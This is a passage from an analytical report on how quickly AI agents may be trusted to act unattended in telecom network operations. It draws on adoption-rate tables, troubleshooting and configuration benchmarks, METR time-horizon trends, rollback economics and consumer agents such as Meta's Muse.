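These cases cover very different periods, so comparing them requires a common measure. If a share s of organisations has adopted something after t years, and the pace was constant, a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^(1/t) of the remaining organisations adopted it each year. For example, 87% adoption after five years means that about 34% of the remaining organisations adopted each year. Real adoption is rarely so even, but the measure allows a rough comparison. The last column gives the chance that an organisation that has not yet adopted will do so within three years.

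| Scope | Past case | Period | Share reached | Holdouts moving each year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | Operators with at least one self-organising function | 2008–2013 | 87% | 34% | 71% |
| Single task | Datadog's Kubernetes customers with automatic scaling | 2009–2025 | 64% | 6% | 17% |
| Whole domain | Parts of telecom networks at Level 3 or above | 2019–2024 | 46% | 12% | 31% |
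| Whole domain | Driverless metro lines | 1981–2023 | 14% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Whole organisation | Operators at Level 3 or above | 2019–2026 | 21% | 3% | 10% |
| Whole organisation | Operators claiming Level 4 | 2019–2025 | 4–6% | About 1% | 2–3% |

The rates of 6% and 34% imply that half of organisations adopt software for a single task within about 2 to 11 years, if it already works with their equipment and its mistakes are easy to undo. The 34% rate is probably too high for software that acts unattended, because some of the functions may only have recommended changes. If a task needs rival manufacturers to cooperate first, the relevant precedent is the IETF's control plane, which had no widely adopted version on commercial routers after 11 years.

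The rates for whole domains, such as a radio network or a metro line, are the least certain. The 46% comes from respondents who graded their own systems generously, so 12% a year is better treated as an upper limit. The metro rate is low partly because many lines opened before driverless trains existed and would have to be converted. TM Forum's validations don't narrow the gap between the two rates, because each covers one job within a domain.

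At a constant 3% a year, half of operators would reach Level 3 across their whole organisations around 2040. Extending the straight line from 2020 gives a date around 2034, so any date in the 2030s is defensible for Level 3. The 1% figure for Level 4 is probably too high, because it is based on what companies told Webb and the IBM Institute for Business Value, accepted without adjustment.

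## How far the record applies to AI agents

Past rates of adoption are a good guide to AI agents only if the agents face the same obstacles. The earlier programmes mostly used fixed rules, or models that engineers had built for one system. AI agents use a general language model, which takes a goal in ordinary words, works with tools such as a router's command line, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out that work on these agents returns to the self-managing systems Kephart and Chess described in 2003. Network operations are the most direct test of whether agents will spread faster than the earlier programmes, because agents there have to work with the same equipment and the same cautious managers.

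### Agents in network operations

Language models were first used for advisory work. The same survey found that early deployments mostly grouped related events, analysed incidents afterwards or helped staff build database queries. Large internet companies have since gone further. *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a test for troubleshooting agents, lists ByteDance systems that diagnose faults through dialogue, Meta systems that use several agents to handle events, and Alibaba systems that locate faults and find their causes.

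But developers have tested such systems only on incidents with a real fault and an accurate report, according to *FaulT-Bench*. In practice, reports can name the wrong device or describe a fault in a healthy network. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 reports, and its network is at fault in only 200 cases. An agent that finds the right cause of 95% of real faults would do very well in the usual tests. If it also wrongly diagnoses a fault in 10% of the healthy cases, it will propose 190 correct repairs and 80 repairs for faults that don't exist. Those 80 would waste engineers' time in an open loop, while a closed loop would apply them to a working network without human review.

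Fierce Network reported that TM Forum's March 2026 study described "significant change" since mid-2025, with AI agents as the main cause, and that some operators thought they could eventually resolve 95% of trouble tickets without human intervention. Yet the share of companies at Level 3 or above had barely moved, so any effect so far must be mostly in single jobs, such as the one NBN Co's agent does for its fixed wireless service.

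The network engineers Eckert and Clemm (2026) gave a more sober description in July in *AI for Autonomous Networking*, a draft submitted to the IETF. They wrote that the industry already uses agents systematically to analyse network data, for example to detect anomalies and security violations, but that agents that change a network's configuration "very rarely (if at all)" run without a human administrator in the loop. They attribute this to the risk that a model's mistake will cause a bigger problem than the one the model was meant to solve. They give no figures, but their account is compatible with a few exceptions like NBN Co.

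Research on cloud services shows a similar pattern. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classified 22 systems that use language models by what each did in tests, rather than what its designers hoped it would do later. Fourteen were copilots, which advise a person who then does the work. Six could investigate by themselves but not change anything. Only two could alter the system they managed, both within narrow limits, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in live use. The review covers research published up to August 2026 and excludes marketing claims, so it could miss systems that companies run privately, as Google ran Borg for years.

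### How agents fail at network configuration

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents configure networks without help. The Tsinghua University researchers ran manufacturers' own router software in an emulator, so an agent typed the same commands and got the same replies as an engineer would. The agent could read the current settings, change them, run diagnostic commands, wait for the network to settle, and submit its work. Hidden tests then checked whether the network behaved as required, and the agent passed only if every test succeeded.

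In one task, the agent had to steer traffic for particular addresses along a chosen path. This required writing lists matching those addresses, adjusting a route's metric, and choosing the right router, port and direction for the change. An error in any of these could send the traffic the wrong way, even if the routers accepted every command.

The researchers collected 3,840 attempts at 480 tasks. Agents with the best models solved many of the tasks, but their reliability varied across settings. Agents with weaker models often failed for reasons that had little to do with router commands. They departed from their specifications, planned badly, or gave up after an unexpected reply. Departing from specifications is the most worrying of these failures for unattended use, because a router rejects invalid commands but carries out valid ones that nobody wanted. Liu and colleagues thought few operators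 would let an agent configure a live network directly, and considered this caution justified.

Agents can also invent facts, and one error can lead to another. Gabriele Di Piazza told Fierce Network that, for these reasons, operators must build up trust again. Each new model partly restarts that process.

If an operator has already tested its rollback and its limits on how many devices one program can change, much of the evidence from those tests still applies when an agent makes the changes. Operators that invested in safeguards for older automation should therefore be able to trust agents sooner than those that kept everything manual.

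### Models that write the software

Eckert and Clemm propose a way to use language models without letting them make decisions in a live network. The model writes conventional automation software, and the software runs the network:

1. An engineer describes what the software should do. At first the description would need technical detail about network protocols, but later it might only need to state the desired outcome.
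2. The model writes the program.
3. The program runs in a simulated network made of virtual copies of the real devices. The model finds its mistakes there, corrects them and tests again.
4. Where possible, formal methods check the program, which means proving mathematically that it obeys certain rules.
5. Routers download the finished program and run it without the model.

The advantage is that engineers can inspect a conventional program and test its internal steps, and the program doesn't change when the supplier releases a new model. Simulation also makes the tests faster. In the earlier break-even example without rollback, an operator needed 75,000 clean runs, or about four years of live operation. If each simulated test takes ten minutes and 100 simulated networks run at once, 75,000 tests take just over five days.

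Those tests cover only what the simulation includes. If one real case in 1,000 involves something it leaves out, such as a cable in the wrong port, no number of simulated tests can show that the program makes fewer than one harmful error in 25,000 cases. The operator would still need some experience with the live network, but could start with much more confidence after the simulated tests.

The full proposal also depends on routers that can run third-party software, and preferably on the IETF's control plane, which few if any commercial routers have. The programs would have access to a router's most powerful commands, yet the draft's security section contains only "TBD". The proposal is an early design, and operators are unlikely to deploy all of it soon.

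They don't have to wait for all of it, though. An operator could have a model write the kind of scripts its central systems already use, test them in simulation and have an engineer review them once. Software would then make thousands of changes unattended, as at Facebook. AI could greatly increase automation this way without giving agents any authority over the network, and a forecast that counted only autonomous agents would miss most of the change.

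### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They wrote that use in such fields lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the medical software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but did much worse in hospitals.

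Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think such delays could be shortened, and want researchers to work out how institutions could test drugs faster.

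Telecom companies fit this account well. About a third had introduced generative AI into network operations by early 2026, but few had changed who makes the decisions. Google and Facebook also fit it, since they designed their organisations and equipment around automation. But because the account fits both fast and slow adopters, it can't be used to forecast adoption without some way to tell in advance which organisations will change quickly.

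The argument is also weaker where the delay comes from work that agents can do. Correcting an inventory, writing an adapter for an old router and preparing test cases are slow because skilled people have little time for them. An agent could shorten those jobs even if the organisation stayed the same, but it could not shorten a regulator's review or make a manager willing to take responsibility for an outage. The slow and fast forecasts therefore differ partly on how much of the past delay came from such work and how much from getting permission.

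### The case for fast adoption

AI agents built on general models can skip some of the work that held IBM back. The researchers who built Unity had to measure a website's response times by hand before the software could allocate servers to it. An agent can read the manual, inspect the system and get a rough idea of how it works without needing a model built for that system.

An agent can also attempt the diagnosis that cloud companies' reconciliation loops leave out. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new version of a payment program that gradually fills a server's memory. Payments slow down, customers' requests repeat, and the extra traffic slows payments further. Restarting the program helps for a while, but the problem returns until somebody goes back to the old version. A simple loop would keep restarting the program, while an agent could notice that the trouble began with the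 new version and propose removing it.

Some people in the industry expect rapid results. Roy Chua, the AvidThink analyst, told Fierce Network that 20 engineers could run a nationwide network with the right tools, and that he expected this within three years. Cathal Kennedy, acting technology chief of the Norwegian operator Telenor, had also mentioned 20 engineers, but as an ideal he described as pie in the sky.

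The strongest evidence for a fast forecast is the pace of improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year. Nothing in autonomic computing or telecom automation improved at a comparable rate.

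The exact length of the horizon is uncertain, but its growth rate is less so. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in the post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

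It matters more whether the gains carry over to work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR also had models design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between such open-ended tasks and those with checkable answers. In their first experiments, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that agents wrote.

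Much network repair suits AI agents because software can test whether traffic reaches its destination. There is no similar test for deciding what the network should achieve, or which customers should get worse service when it can't serve everyone. This suggests agents will take over execution and diagnosis well before intent, the same order as in TM Forum's levels.

### Whether agents are reliable enough

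A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails at half of 27-hour tasks, which no operator would accept. Repairs are usually much shorter, however, and models are more reliable on short tasks. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the time horizon. With a 27-hour horizon, it would fail at a six-minute repair about once in 390 attempts.

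Benchmarks may overstate the models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The table shows the effect of assuming that the horizon for network repairs is also 1/33 of METR's figure. In the earlier example, unattended action required an error rate below 1 in 250 with reliable rollback and below 1 in 25,000 without it.

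| Case | Time horizon | Failures on a six-minute repair | Good enough with rollback? | Good enough without? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figure today | 27 hours | 1 in 390 | Yes | No |
| 33 times shorter | 49 minutes | 1 in 12 | No | No |
| METR's figure after two more years at this pace | 2,700 hours | 1 in 40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 33 times shorter, after the same two years | 83 hours | 1 in 1,200 | Yes | No |

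The calculation treats every failure as harmful, which is too pessimistic, since an agent that gives up may leave the network as it was. Assuming a constant failure rate is probably too optimistic, because some short repairs depend on information the agent doesn't have. The last row is also optimistic if Naam is right that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

Even so, the table suggests that lack of capability will delay agents much less than it delayed earlier software. For short repairs that can be rolled back reliably, agents may be reliable enough already or within a couple of years. An operator would still have to collect evidence from its own network, however quickly the models improve.

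### What an agent's mistake can cost

Better models make errors less often, but they don't reduce the damage an error can do. An agent may even do more damage than a script, because a script that restarts a port can do nothing else, while an agent with full command-line access can do anything an engineer can. The operator can limit the agent to a few safe commands, and both of the systems in Zhao and colleagues' review that could make changes had such restrictions. But restricting an agent removes some of the flexibility that made it more useful than a script.

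Agents that share a model may also make the same mistake at the same time, for example at all 1,000 of an operator's sites. Asking a second copy of the model to review each change would not be an independent check.

Eckert and Clemm argue that automation in a well-designed data centre can always undo its mistakes because management traffic runs on a separate network. Facebook's 2021 outage is a reason to doubt "always". Separate networks do help, but their cost makes them less common outside data centres. An agent can't supply a separate network, but it can write recovery procedures and test them in simulation, which should improve rollback. Agents therefore reduce this obstacle only a little.

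### Old equipment and poor records

Agents differ most from earlier automation in how they integrate with devices. They can use the command line, as the agents in NetConfArena did, so they don't need a special software interface that covers everything a device can do. A language model can also recognize that one maker's "up" and another's "active" both describe a working link, a difference in wording that a script would mishandle.

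Eckert and Clemm expect agents to handle such differences between manufacturers and software versions, at least when only the wording or format differs. Differences in meaning are harder to handle. One manufacturer might call a link active when its cable carries a signal, and another only when customers' traffic can use it. An agent that translated the word correctly would still draw the wrong conclusion.

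If agents cut the cost of connecting each family of equipment, automating many rarely changed devices would become worthwhile. But operators would still collect little evidence about how safely an agent works on each device, so they would have to rely heavily on simulation.

Inaccurate records are a harder problem. An agent that relies on a wrong inventory entry can disconnect a customer, just as a script can. It can lower that risk by checking the port for traffic first. It could also compare the whole inventory with the network and list the differences, but it couldn't always tell which version was right. A port with no traffic may be unused, or it may be a hospital's backup line. Somebody who knows the customer has to decide, although the agent can reduce the number of cases that need a decision.

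Agents therefore make integration much easier, though it remains an obstacle. This is the best reason to expect them to spread faster than the IETF's control plane, which needed rival manufacturers to rebuild their routers before most customers could benefit.

### Who gains and who takes the blame

Even with a better model, managers who remove an approval step still risk being blamed for an outage. Their decision may become harder to defend for a while, since people will ask why the company trusted a new kind of software that can invent facts.

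Eckert and Clemm think it makes commercial sense for manufacturers to sell agents as add-ons to existing products. They compare this to putting a robot in the driver's seat of an ordinary car. Operators can adopt such agents without replacing their equipment, but manufacturers then have little reason to redesign that equipment so that mistakes are easier to contain.

Consumers face neither of these problems. They get the benefit of the agents they choose and bear much of the loss, and they have no old inventory to correct. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. People set up more than 10 million agents in six weeks, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel. Shopping was its most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200.

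Errors also cost less in shopping than in network repairs. Suppose checking an order takes a dollar's worth of the shopper's time, and returning a wrong order costs $20. Skipping the check is worthwhile if the agent gets fewer than 1 order in 20 wrong. If the order is a $200 purchase that the shopper can't return, the limit is 1 in 200. Both limits are easier to meet than those for the network repairs, though skipping a check also saves the shopper only a dollar's worth of time.

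Businesses may be slower to cooperate. Meta is developing a standard with Shopify, Walmart and others that would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a company's agent. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects uneven adoption because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. Router manufacturers had a similar reason not to help rivals' software manage their equipment. But Muse can use ordinary websites, so it is useful to its first customers before businesses agree on a standard.

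### Set-ups, use and unattended use

Setting up an agent is different from using it. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data that put the number of people who gave Muse at least one instruction a week at just over 3 million, and the number who used it in some way at more than 4 million. Those figures may predate the 10 million set-ups, so dividing them by 10 million gives only a rough idea of the share of people who kept using Muse. Zuckerberg said that a quarter of the people who had adopted Muse used it daily.

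None of these figures shows how often Muse acts without approval. About a million people a week used it without giving it an instruction. Some may have had it carrying out tasks they had set earlier, which would be close to unattended use, while others may only have read its messages. The value of the purchases doesn't show how much Muse bought without approval, because shoppers may have confirmed each purchase.

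| Group | What the figure counts | Figure | What it shows about unattended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers in the United States and Canada | Muse agents set up in six weeks | Over 10 million | Nothing directly |
| Muse users | People who give it an instruction each week | Over 3 million | Nothing directly |
| Telecom operators in TM Forum's survey | Companies with generative AI in network operations | About 32% | Little, because much of this use can be advisory |
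| Published systems for running cloud services | Systems that could make changes in tests | 2 of 22 | Both had narrow limits |

The first figure supports a forecast that consumers will try agents quickly, but it doesn't show how soon companies will let agents change important systems. A better measure for that would be the share of an agent's actions that nobody approved beforehand, reported separately for actions that are easy to undo and those that are not.
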